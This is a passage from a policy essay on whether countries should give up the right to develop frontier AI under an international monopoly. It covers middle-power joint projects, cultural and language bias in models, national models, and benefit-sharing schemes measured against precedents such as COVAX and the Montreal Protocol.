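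Other countries have less leverage, or leverage of a different kind. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 positions that a country can hold. Vietnam hosts four of them, including chip assembly and testing, but its own firms are linked to only one. Swiss firms are linked to nine, but only one of those is on Swiss territory. Hosting an activity or having firms linked to it does not prove that a government controls it, so neither government could be sure of carrying out a threat to withhold it.

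Stanford's memo on AI sovereignty adds that such leverage may work only once, because the other side finds new suppliers (Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance). The right to develop has the same weakness in a permanent treaty, since a country can trade it away only once and then has less to bargain with if the monopolist disappoints it.

The loss of skills is harder to judge. If only a tenth of research compute goes into final runs, engineers can learn a good deal from smaller experiments that a treaty would still allow, though they would learn less about methods that work only at large scale. Buying chips would not be enough to build a frontier model, since staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the frontier models that Epoch AI studied. A country with no frontier engineers has no skills to lose, but it might persuade emigrants to return, and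 a ban would remove the most interesting work it could offer them.

### Whether middle powers could build it together

Few countries could use the right alone, but several could use it together. Abecassis and colleagues, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a joint project of what they call AI bridge powers, mid-sized economies with talent, data and some compute but not enough to compete separately. They claim that such a partnership "can feasibly produce frontier AI models".

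Training a model jointly makes economic sense. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short article based on the same proposal, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. The partners would pay for training once, and each could then run the model as much as it needed on its own machines.

The hardware to train a single model also seems to be within reach. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, Jupiter could complete 10²⁶ operations, as many as most of the 2026 Claude models took, in about 120 days. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027.

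A research programme would need much more computing. If the final run uses only a tenth of the total, the whole programme would occupy Jupiter for more than three years, leaving no time for the scientists it was meant to serve. The partners could save some of that time by copying methods others had already tested, but then they would be following the frontier. The European Union's commitments of over €20 billion would buy roughly one leading cluster at the prices Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, and they concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more. Leicht estimated that a similar project would cost $500 billion over four years.

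Their evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, but it does not show that she would move back. The project would also run on American chips, as they acknowledge, so the United States could slow it down without breaking any promise.

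The claim is therefore believable if it means building one good model some way behind the leaders, but doubtful if it means staying at the frontier. Its proponents reply that even a project that fell short would train engineers and give members more weight in negotiations. That seems right, though these benefits are more modest than independence.

### Whether access is enough

The Tony Blair Institute disagrees, arguing that most countries cannot match the frontier and do not need to, and that they will gain more by using AI widely than by building it. It recommends that they negotiate secure access to the best foreign models and adapt open-weight and smaller models to their own needs.

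Falling prices support this advice. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If a country can rent last year's best performance for a thirteenth of what it cost then, it has less reason to train an equivalent model itself, even if training has become cheap too.

No foreign government can switch off a copy of an open-weight model that a country already has. These models are also good enough for serious work. In an Epoch test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

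Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this supply will last. Some licences restrict military use, and governments may stop companies from publishing models that could help an attacker. The Firefox test gives governments an obvious reason to do so. The size of the present gap is unclear even in the Blueprint, which puts the lag behind the best closed models at more than six months in one place and at three months, for certain capabilities, in another. The Stanford memo treats the future gap as a central uncertainty and suggests that countries separate tasks that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do. A tax office could probably manage with a year-old model, but that might not be enough for a team defending a power grid against the newest models.

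The access strategy also depends on other countries using their right to develop frontier AI. Open-weight models exist because companies in China, the United States and elsewhere are free to train and publish them, and competition between those companies helps keep prices down. A monopoly would end both open-weight releases and competition at the frontier, so even a country that never meant to build anything could lose its cheapest source of advanced AI.

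### Three futures for a country without a programme

| | Monopoly with a vote | Dependence on American or Chinese firms | Joint project of middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems available | The best, if the monopolist keeps its promises | Close to the best, on terms that firms and their governments set | The project's own, probably behind the leaders, as well as foreign ones |
| Who could cut the country off | The council's majority, or the countries hosting the data centres | A firm or its government | The other partners, or the United States by withholding chips |
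| Alternatives after a cut-off | Ageing copies and models below the limit | Rival firms and open-weight models | Rival firms and open-weight models |
| Say over development | A vote, perhaps a very small one | Almost none | Considerable for large contributors |
| Right to develop | Lost at the frontier | Kept but unused | Kept and partly used |

The joint project is a real possibility for Canada or Germany, and a monopoly would rule it out, so their right is worth more than their present programmes suggest. Depending on foreign firms is cheaper, but the American restriction of June 2026 showed the risk of doing so and the value of another supplier. These countries would have good reason to refuse a monopoly unless it gave them much more influence than the small voting shares in Forethought's design would.

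Bangladesh and Kenya would be unlikely to get large roles in a project for countries with substantial talent and compute. They now depend on firms that they cannot vote for or regulate effectively. A monopoly that gave them secure access and a meaningful vote could be an improvement, particularly if they believed that a race between the leaders might end in disaster. However, it would also replace several competing suppliers with one. The value of that exchange depends much more on the terms of supply than on the loss of frontier programmes they were never likely to build.

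## Language, culture and the refusal of one developer's systems

A country with cheap, secure access to a monopolist's AI systems would still depend on the monopolist's choices about language and values. The cultural objection is that a people should be able to make those choices for itself, especially once AI helps teach its children and draft its laws. Governments made similar arguments about foreign news and film long before AI, and some of these became treaty law.

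### Peoples, states and minorities

Under the first article of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, all peoples have a right of self-determination, by which they "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The other human rights covenant of 1966 has the same first article. A people could cite the word "freely" against a monopoly, but an elected government that joined one could reply that its people had freely chosen to join.

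The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, and a state may contain several. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their own culture and use their own language. The UN Human Rights Committee explained in *General Comment No. 23* (1994) that these minority rights are separate from self-determination and belong to individuals. A state must protect them from violation by other people in the country and by its own lawmakers, courts and officials.

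A state that claims a right to build AI in the name of its culture is usually speaking for the majority. For some minorities, a national model could therefore be a greater threat than a foreign one. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a Tibetan user has no say in what that means. An international developer with a duty to serve every language might treat such users better than their own government would.

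### From news agencies to digital culture

In the 1970s four Western news agencies supplied most of the foreign news that newspapers in poor countries printed. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, set up a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride to study how information flowed around the world. Its report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), complained that a few rich countries and multinational companies had a virtual monopoly on communications technology. It urged developing countries to build their own news agencies, publishers and broadcasting studios, to develop all their languages and to support independent research.

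The commission asked for cheaper satellite services and a fairer division of orbits and radio frequencies, but it did not expect every country to launch satellites. Under that arrangement, a country would make its own programmes and share the most expensive equipment. This is similar to having local AI systems built on a common base.

The United States and Britain condemned the MacBride report, and both left UNESCO within five years. *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO* (2010) recounts that UNESCO turned to other topics and let the report go out of print. Critics had feared that governments would use "communication policies" to control journalists. The same fear applies to AI, because a government that demands control over AI for the sake of its culture may also want to control what its citizens can ask it.

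UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) gave states firmer legal support by affirming their sovereign right to protect and promote cultural expression on their territory. It passed by 148 votes to 2 with four abstentions, according to the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (2005), and the United States voted against it. Under the convention, a government may subsidise artists, make rules about language and help independent producers get access to the means of production, but it may not use the convention to restrict human rights such as freedom of expression.

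A government that funds a national language model could reasonably cite these provisions, since the convention covers cultural expression whatever technology people use. They would be less helpful against a monopoly, because the convention does not change its parties' obligations under other treaties. A state that had promised not to train frontier AI could not use the convention to escape that promise.

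In February 2026 the convention's governing committee recommended an additional protocol for the digital environment. The convention's full membership, which the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (2026) puts at 160 states and the European Union, must still adopt it. Support on the committee was nearly unanimous, according to the federation's Canadian member, the CDCE (2026). Both groups campaign for people who work in the arts, and their main demand is protection from AI. The federation objected to recognising a "right to use AI" in the name of artistic freedom.

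### Four ways a developer's choices reach the user

A developer first chooses the training text, and many draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. English makes up 41 per cent of it, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). Arabic, with about 370 million speakers, makes up 0.65 per cent, and Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001 per cent each. A model that uses this mixture is trained on far more text about Thanksgiving than about Bhutanese festivals, and foreigners wrote much of the text about Bhutan.

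The developer then decides how to split text into tokens. Software collects a vocabulary of frequent fragments from sample text, and because most of the sample is English, a common word such as "peace" usually becomes a single token. The Amharic word for peace, *selam*, has three characters, and computers store each one as three bytes. If the vocabulary contains no Amharic fragments, the model reads each byte as a separate token, nine in all. Companies charge by the token and models can process only a limited number at once, so an Amharic speaker pays more and is limited to shorter documents. Nine to one is a worst case, since newer vocabularies cover more scripts.

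After this first stage of training, raters pick the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. If most raters prefer frankness to deference, the model will write franker letters to employers wherever it is used.

The developer decides what the model should refuse to do. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which American law protects, and Thailand imprisons people for insulting the king. If a monopolist applied one set of rules everywhere, it would impose some countries' limits on the rest. If it followed each country's law, it would censor for any government that wanted it to.

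A country that adapts a finished model can change the model's refusals and preferences fairly easily. Training it further on local text takes more data and computing power. The token vocabulary is the hardest part to replace, because everything the model has learned depends on it.

### What models do to values and writing

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten questions from international values surveys to five versions of OpenAI's GPT, including whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. They placed the answers on a standard map of cultural values, whose two scales run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression, and measured each model's distance on it from 107 countries and territories.

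All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Its average distance from all the countries was 2.42, about the same as GPT-3's 2.39, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 four years earlier.

Tao and colleagues reduced the average distance to 1.57 by telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The instruction reduced the distance for 71 per cent of countries, so a government could not rely on it without checking.

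Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does for its users. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task. In the paper's own test of twenty models, the framing of the questions could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, though the models' ranking stayed much the same. Only three of the fourteen earlier tests it reviewed reported how reliable their measurements were. Comparing scores from different tests therefore cannot show whether today's models are less Western than GPT-4o.

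*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) gives more direct evidence. In its experiment, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote a request to a boss for leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words to about half of them. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival always Christmas.

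Most Indian writers ignored those first suggestions, but their style still changed, and corrected grammar did not explain the change. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A simple classifier could identify the writer's country from the leave request 83 per cent of the time when it was written without AI and 60 per cent when it was written with AI. Indians who used the suggestions described Diwali through lights, sweets and family gatherings, and left out details such as the worship of the goddess Lakshmi.

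The sample was small, and Indians who do online jobs in English are probably closer to American culture than most other Indians. The Americans' essays also became more alike, so some of the effect comes from many people using the same assistant, whatever its culture. An international monopoly could make that problem worse even if its staff came from every country.

### Whether the language gap is closing

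Models are worse at languages with little online text, but Burkert and colleagues found that this gap has shrunk with successive releases. They had more than 50 models translate English into 29 other languages and back, then checked how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality closely followed a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale.

The performance gap between languages with plenty of text and those with little is still large. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on languages with plenty of text and 79.4 on those with little. The next-best model on languages with little text, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, scored 64.4.

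Fluent translation can also hide a weak grasp of the language. Burkert and colleagues asked linguists to write sentences with errors of a kind not found in English. The best model scored 0.36 at spotting them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers chose sentences that current models found hard, so the score exaggerates how often a model would miss an ordinary mistake. They also work for RWS, a language-services company that benefits if AI still needs linguists.

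Their choice of languages shows how a language without a state can be left out. They excluded Kurdish, which has millions of speakers, because it has two competing standards, two scripts and no single authority on correct usage. Excluding it made their results more reliable, but a developer that used the same criteria to choose its training data would leave Kurdish speakers with a worse model.

The companies with the strongest closed models now tend to serve small languages best. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the closed models averaged 79 to 84 per cent, while no open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60. *LoWAgent* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. GPT-6 and other closed models did worse outside English, but the scores of open models fell further, and most of them dropped furthest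 in Amharic.

These results complicate both sides' arguments. A Zulu-speaking nurse would probably get better answers from a frontier model built abroad than from a weaker open model that her government had adapted, which supports the case for a well-run monopoly. But no company leads at everything. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was best at translation, Claude Opus 4.6 at writing correct code from instructions in many languages, and a small Gemini model at writing in some of the hardest languages. Under a monopoly, users could no longer switch to whichever developer handled their language well.

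### National and regional models

Several governments have paid for models of their own, and many of these are adaptations of foreign ones.

| Programme | Starting point | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland, 2025 | Trained from scratch | A fully open model covering more than 1,000 languages |
| SEA-LION, Singapore, since 2023 | First version from scratch; later ones adapt Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen | Languages of South-East Asia |
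| Latam-GPT, led by Chile, 2026 | Adapts Llama | Latin American history, culture and usage |
| Sarvam-M, India, 2025 | Adapts a model from the French company Mistral | Indian languages |
| Param-1, India, 2025 | Trained from scratch | Hindi and English |

Singapore's developers first trained small models from scratch, then got better results by continuing to train much stronger foreign models on regional text. In India, Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a foreign model and later trained larger models from scratch with government support, partly to reduce dependence on foreign developers.

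Training a model from scratch let the Swiss make choices that they would have inherited by adapting an existing one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a team mostly from Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre. They published the training data as well as the weights, excluded websites that had opted out, and took about 40 per cent of the text from languages other than English. In their tests, Apertus translated into Romansh, which some 60,000 Swiss people speak, better than a Llama model of the same size.

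The tests of local benefit are encouraging but narrow. SEA-LION's adapted models have beaten the foreign models they started from on a set of South-East Asian tests, but the Singaporean organisation that develops SEA-LION also runs those tests. Tests like these can show that a model answers more questions correctly in Thai or Romansh, but they provide little evidence on whether pupils learn more from it or people prefer it to ChatGPT. None of these models matches the best American systems overall, so a user may have to choose between local knowledge and general ability.

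### The case for one base and many versions

The harm to culture comes from the systems people use, whoever trained them. If a country can alter those systems enough, it needs a right to choose and adapt AI, but a right to train frontier models adds little. A monopolist could build one powerful base model and let each country or language community adapt it with its own texts, raters and rules.

This is technically plausible, because large models already contain a good deal of information about cultural differences. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how models internally represent 43 countries with how people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. Countries that a model represented as similar tended to have similar values, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. The match is far from perfect, but it would give a local team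 something to build on.

Adaptation also takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a finished model of the same size on another 200 billion tokens of local text would take about 8.4 × 10²², or one seventy-fifth as many.

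The objection is that a base model still limits what can be built on it. *Beyond English* (2026) tested AI models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. Some performed almost as badly with instructions in languages other than English as with no instructions at all, probably because their base models had been trained on little text in those languages. Models with more multilingual bases did better.

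Iceland had the same problem with chatbots. A local company, Miðeind, first tried to adapt GPT-3 with about 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the results were disappointing. In 2023 its volunteers worked with OpenAI to rate and correct the responses of GPT-4, a much stronger model, and the results were better. Iceland could do this without building a frontier model of its own, but only because a developer was willing to improve one for a country of fewer than 400,000 people.

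Both examples show that a good base model is important, but not that each country must train its own. Members of a monopoly could ask for a guaranteed share of the training text and a vocabulary that represents their scripts fairly. National libraries and broadcasters hold text and recordings that no web archive contains, so even small countries could contribute. The monopolist could also train two or three base models on different mixtures of text, which would give users some choice at extra cost.

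### Where adaptation conflicts with safety

Adapting a model thoroughly to a country's language and culture requires access to its weights, or at least permission to train them further. A monopolist would want to keep the weights secret, and further training can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes with only a few examples. The monopolist would therefore want to approve each local version. When a country objected to a refusal, the monopolist would have to decide whether the objection reflected a cultural difference or would be dangerous to accommodate.

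The monopolist could easily refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas, which no culture needs, and accommodate a country's preference for formal greetings, which threatens nobody. It would be much harder to decide whether a model should help a government find blasphemers, because the government might call this a cultural matter, while the people it was searching for would disagree. The 2005 convention's human rights clause gives the monopolist a principle for refusing, but member states would still dispute how to apply it.

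If the monopolist allowed only superficial changes, countries would have a better cultural case for building their own models, but most would still not need to build at the frontier. Apertus took less than a third of the compute that Belfield estimates for GPT-4. That was still six times MAGIC's suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, although the smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, would have been just under it. Cultural needs are therefore a good reason to set the limit higher, or to exempt models that regulators have found safe.

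A government can answer that people will abandon a local model if the monopolist's is much more capable. A student may accept clumsy Swahili from a system that can solve her chemistry problem. A right to build only weaker models would then do little to protect the culture. This is a serious argument, and it supports a right to build at the frontier if the monopolist refuses to let members adapt its best systems.

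Even so, few peoples could use that right. Romansh and Quechua speakers have no state of their own to build a frontier model, so they would depend on someone else's base model with or without a monopoly. Japanese and Hindi speakers have much more to gain from their governments' freedom to build one.

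## Benefit-sharing as payment for giving up the right

Few countries can expect to develop frontier AI soon, so supporters of a monopoly might offer them benefits for giving up the right to do so. Benefit-sharing means giving states access, computing power, money, technology or votes in exchange for, or alongside, limits on their own development. A government considering an offer would want to know how much the benefits were worth and how easily the monopolist could withdraw them.

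### What a monopolist could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what states could share into the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. It adds that a say in governance could be a benefit. A monopolist could offer all of these.

| Benefit | Objection it answers best | How easily the monopolist could withdraw it |
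|---|---|---|
| Finished services, such as an AI tutor | Development, in part: people gain from AI without learning to build it | Within hours |
| Access to a model | Culture, if members may adapt the model | Within hours if it runs on the monopolist's machines; a member's own copy stays but ages |
| Compute | Development and culture, since members can train permitted models | Within hours for cloud computing; with difficulty for chips on a member's territory |
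| Money | Development, and the loss of future income | Easily for future payments; hardly at all for past ones |
| Technology and training | Development and security, since a member could restart its own programme | Not at all |
| Votes | Rule by outsiders | Only by changing the treaty or ignoring it |

Services and online access are the safest benefits to share because the monopolist keeps control of them, but that control also lets it cut a country off overnight. Know-how and working copies of a model stay with whoever receives them, which makes them the most reliable benefits and also the most dangerous. Money paid in advance avoids this tradeoff because the recipient can keep it without learning how to build a dangerous system.

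Few of these benefits are worth much on their own. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Training a country's engineers may not help that country much, because only about one in five AI researchers trained in India in 2022 reportedly stayed there.

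### What the main schemes would pay for

Of the main schemes, only MAGIC would ask its members to give up frontier development. It has no formula for dividing its proceeds. Most of the proceeds would come from general-purpose systems that it might not develop for years, so members would give up their right at the start and wait for the largest payments. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the consortium could meanwhile run a "compute bank" that let others use its machines remotely.

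The Frontier AI Collaborative would distribute AI without asking anyone to stop building it. According to Ho and colleagues, companies may serve poor countries badly because their models may lack the right languages, their prices may be too high, or they may limit customers' access for fear of imitation. The Collaborative would pool money from members and aid programmes to fix these problems, and would also pay for education and infrastructure. A monopolist could do the same work, but without competitors it would have less reason to do it well.

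Trager and colleagues would reward good regulation through an International AI Organization, which would certify countries whose regulators met its standards. Certified countries could trade freely in AI products. The organisation could inspect companies for governments that lacked the staff, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology. Countries might have to restrict trade with uncertified ones to keep their own certificates, so nobody would need to organise a joint punishment each time a country fell short.

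Market access is a strong incentive, and richer countries give up little by offering it, but most countries already have it. Kenya can buy AI today without a certificate. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could impose new trade controls on a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. A country in that position would be making concessions to regain access it already had.

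They also find that supporters of benefit-sharing have different aims. Some want economic growth in poor countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some want to win allies or secure compliance with safety rules. These aims can conflict. A government that shares AI to gain influence benefits from being able to withdraw it, but a country doesn't fully control technology that another government can withdraw.

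Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. The two countries now compete to win over poorer countries, which can seek benefits from either. An international monopoly that included both would end that competition, so its treaty would have to guarantee those benefits.

### Dividing $100 billion a year

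If the monopolist put $100 billion a year into a fund for its members and every country joined, an equal split among the world's people would give each person about $12 a year, less than the price of one month of that ChatGPT subscription. The table shows how much three countries would receive under different rules.

| Rule | United States | India | Barbados |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per person | $4.2 billion | $18 billion | $3 million |
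| Equal amount per UN member state | $518 million | $518 million | $518 million |
| Share of the world's compute | $75 billion | Part of the $10 billion left after the American and Chinese shares | Almost nothing |

The equal split between states fits the sovereignty argument best, because Barbados has the same legal liberty as India to build frontier AI. But it would give Barbados about $1,800 per resident and India about 35 cents.

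A fund could also pay only those in need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, note that one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. If the fund paid only them, each would get about $120 a year, more than a tenth of their income. Almost none of the money would go to the United States or China, whose laboratories and chips would have made the fund possible.

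No formula can fully reward both need and contribution, because the countries with the greatest need have contributed the least compute. The shares must add up to $100 billion, so giving Bangladesh more on grounds of need leaves less for the countries that supplied the compute. If half the money were divided by population and half by compute, the United States would receive about $40 billion, little more than half of what it could claim by contribution alone, and India would receive $9 billion instead of the $18 billion it could claim by population alone.

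Governments would also dispute how to measure contribution. A measure based on compute would leave out the Dutch machines that make the chips and the Congolese cobalt used in electronics. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further and treat technology as the product of a "global tree of knowledge", a collective practice of creating knowledge that gives people a claim to share in its results.

The conflict is less severe if pooling creates extra wealth. Suppose the separate national industries would have earned $100 billion, and a monopoly earned $130 billion by avoiding duplicated work. The treaty could first pay every country what it would have earned alone, then divide the other $30 billion by population. India would get about $5 billion of that, or $3.60 a person. No country would lose money, but less than a quarter of the total would be available to meet need. Some of the extra profit might come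 from higher prices, in which case poor countries would be funding part of their own payments.

Sharing scientific results and model weights avoids much of this problem because one country can use them without leaving less for another. But the chips needed to run the models are scarce, so members would still have to agree on who gets them.

### What countries were offered in 2026

The sums on offer are far smaller than $100 billion. In February 2026 António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The target comes to less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world. Seven months later, Jahangir and Hendrix still described the capacity-building fund that the Democratic Republic of Congo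 backed as "proposed".

The UN has considered unusual ways to raise the money, all of them voluntary. They include bonds that donors would repay later and cancelling debts if the debtor spends the savings on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Grants could also depend on measurable results.

Sharing expertise has been easier. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network on AI training and research. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched a larger plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February. In October UNDP (2026) announced that officials had met to move it "from launch to delivery".

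Two conferences in November added promises without fixed sums. Xinhua reported that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the UN climate conference COP31, supports wider access to finance, computing power and skills, but its aims "create no new obligations".

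Past spending gives a better idea of what governments will pay. In 2024, the United States announced a $100 million partnership for AI access and skills in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues report that its export bank had approved nearly $8 million over almost four years to help poorer countries buy American AI. None of this money was conditional on the recipient giving up frontier development, so it shows what donors give when they want little in return. They might pay much more for a ban they thought necessary for their own safety.

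### COVAX and the two billion doses

Ho and colleagues take Gavi, the vaccine alliance, as a model for their Collaborative. Gavi helped to run the largest recent attempt to share a scarce new technology. In 2020 Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and an epidemic research fund set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Each country would first receive doses for up to 20 per cent of its people, regardless of how badly the virus had hit it. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries.

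COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. By then, most people in rich countries had received two doses, while about nine in ten people in low-income countries had received none.

COVAX failed to reach its target largely because others had first claim on the vaccines. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one company, the Serum Institute of India, and in March 2021 India restricted exports to vaccinate its own people during a severe wave of infections. The company resumed deliveries to COVAX only that November. When rich countries donated their surplus, many doses arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them.

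COVAX still delivered almost 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi credits it with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. But late delivery matters in a pandemic, and it would also matter with AI if the first countries to get a new system gained a lasting advantage.

An AI monopoly would have one advantage over COVAX, because nobody could outbid the common buyer if there were only one developer. India's export ban is a more worrying precedent. India was a developing country with no wish to harm COVAX, but it kept the vaccine because its own people were dying. A country that hosted the monopolist's data centres might likewise keep scarce compute for itself in an emergency, even if it had signed an agreement to share it.

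### The Pandemic Agreement's exchange

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to prevent a repeat of this. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they made them during a pandemic, so that poor countries would no longer have to wait for rich ones to finish buying. The manufacturers would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

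The agreement left the detailed rules for this exchange to an annex, which negotiators were due to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after sixty countries have ratified it. Manufacturers would also have to sign contracts with the WHO. In 2026 the 20 per cent target therefore did not yet bind any company. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026.

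Developing countries made progress on benefit-sharing because they had something to withhold. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the bird flu virus and stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, the WHO's members agreed on a system for influenza in which manufacturers promise vaccines and other help in return for samples.

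A country that receives no vaccines can refuse to send the next pathogen sample. A permanent AI treaty would not give its members this recurring leverage. Negotiators could recreate it by making the ban renewable, so that members agreed to each new period only after receiving what the monopolist owed them for the last.

### When the payment is too small

A government could refuse benefit-sharing simply because it expected to lose more than it gained. Canada or Japan might value its chance of building frontier AI with partners at far more than $12 a person. Barbados would lose much less by giving up the right and might accept a modest sum.

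States have used payments to overcome this kind of objection before. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India at first stayed out because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund that would pay developing countries the extra cost of switching, and China and India soon joined the protocol. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

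Negotiators could calculate the extra cost because they knew the price of converting a refrigerator factory. Nobody knows what a frontier AI programme will be worth in ten years, so any fixed payment may turn out to be far too low. A treaty could instead give members a percentage of the monopolist's revenue. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues describe, applies similar reasoning to companies. An AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, and would make the promise before it knew whether it would ever earn that much.

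A revenue share would make the payment grow with the value of what members gave up, but it would not settle how to divide the money. Compensating each country for its loss would compete with need and contribution as a principle for dividing it, because it would send more to Canada and India than to Chad.

### When nobody trusts the promise

Offering a larger sum will not persuade a government that doubts it will be paid. Promising more also gives the monopolist more to gain by defaulting, as in the example of the commitment problem. Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave countries worse off than no promise would, because they will have planned around the benefits.

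Governments have good reason to doubt promises of voluntary payments. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. In 2009 they promised to raise $100 billion a year for climate projects in developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that amount in 2022, two years late, and most of the public money was loans.

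Companies have also changed their terms as the sums grew. OpenAI began its commercial business with a cap on investors' profits, so that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, though the parent kept a large stake.

The safest remedy is to pay the states before they give anything up. An independent trust could hold the money and pay members from its earnings, so no parliament would have to approve each payment. At a 4 per cent return, though, the trust would need $2.5 trillion to pay out $100 billion a year. For comparison, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September 2026, according to a Dunya News headline. Members could instead receive shares in the monopolist, a variant of what Dennis and colleagues call an AI Growth Bond. Shares would cost less at the outset, but a monopolist that broke its other promises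 could also withhold dividends.

The treaty could also release a member from the ban automatically if deliveries fell below an agreed level, without anyone having to prove bad faith or win a vote. This would help India much more than Barbados, because India is better able to resume development and its threat to do so is therefore more credible.

### Sharing what the monopoly was meant to contain

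Governments that distrust the monopolist would prefer benefits it could not take back, such as model weights, chips and know-how. But these benefits are also the most likely to defeat the purpose of the ban. The monopolist could not recall a dangerous model once people had copies.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can create new competitors. They cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, encouraging the follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money or finished products can have the opposite effect, because it reduces the harm of losing the race.

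Even safety research may be risky to share. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that MAGIC finds a way to get today's capabilities from much smaller models, which would be easier to control. But applying the same technique to the largest existing models might make them far more powerful, so MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it.

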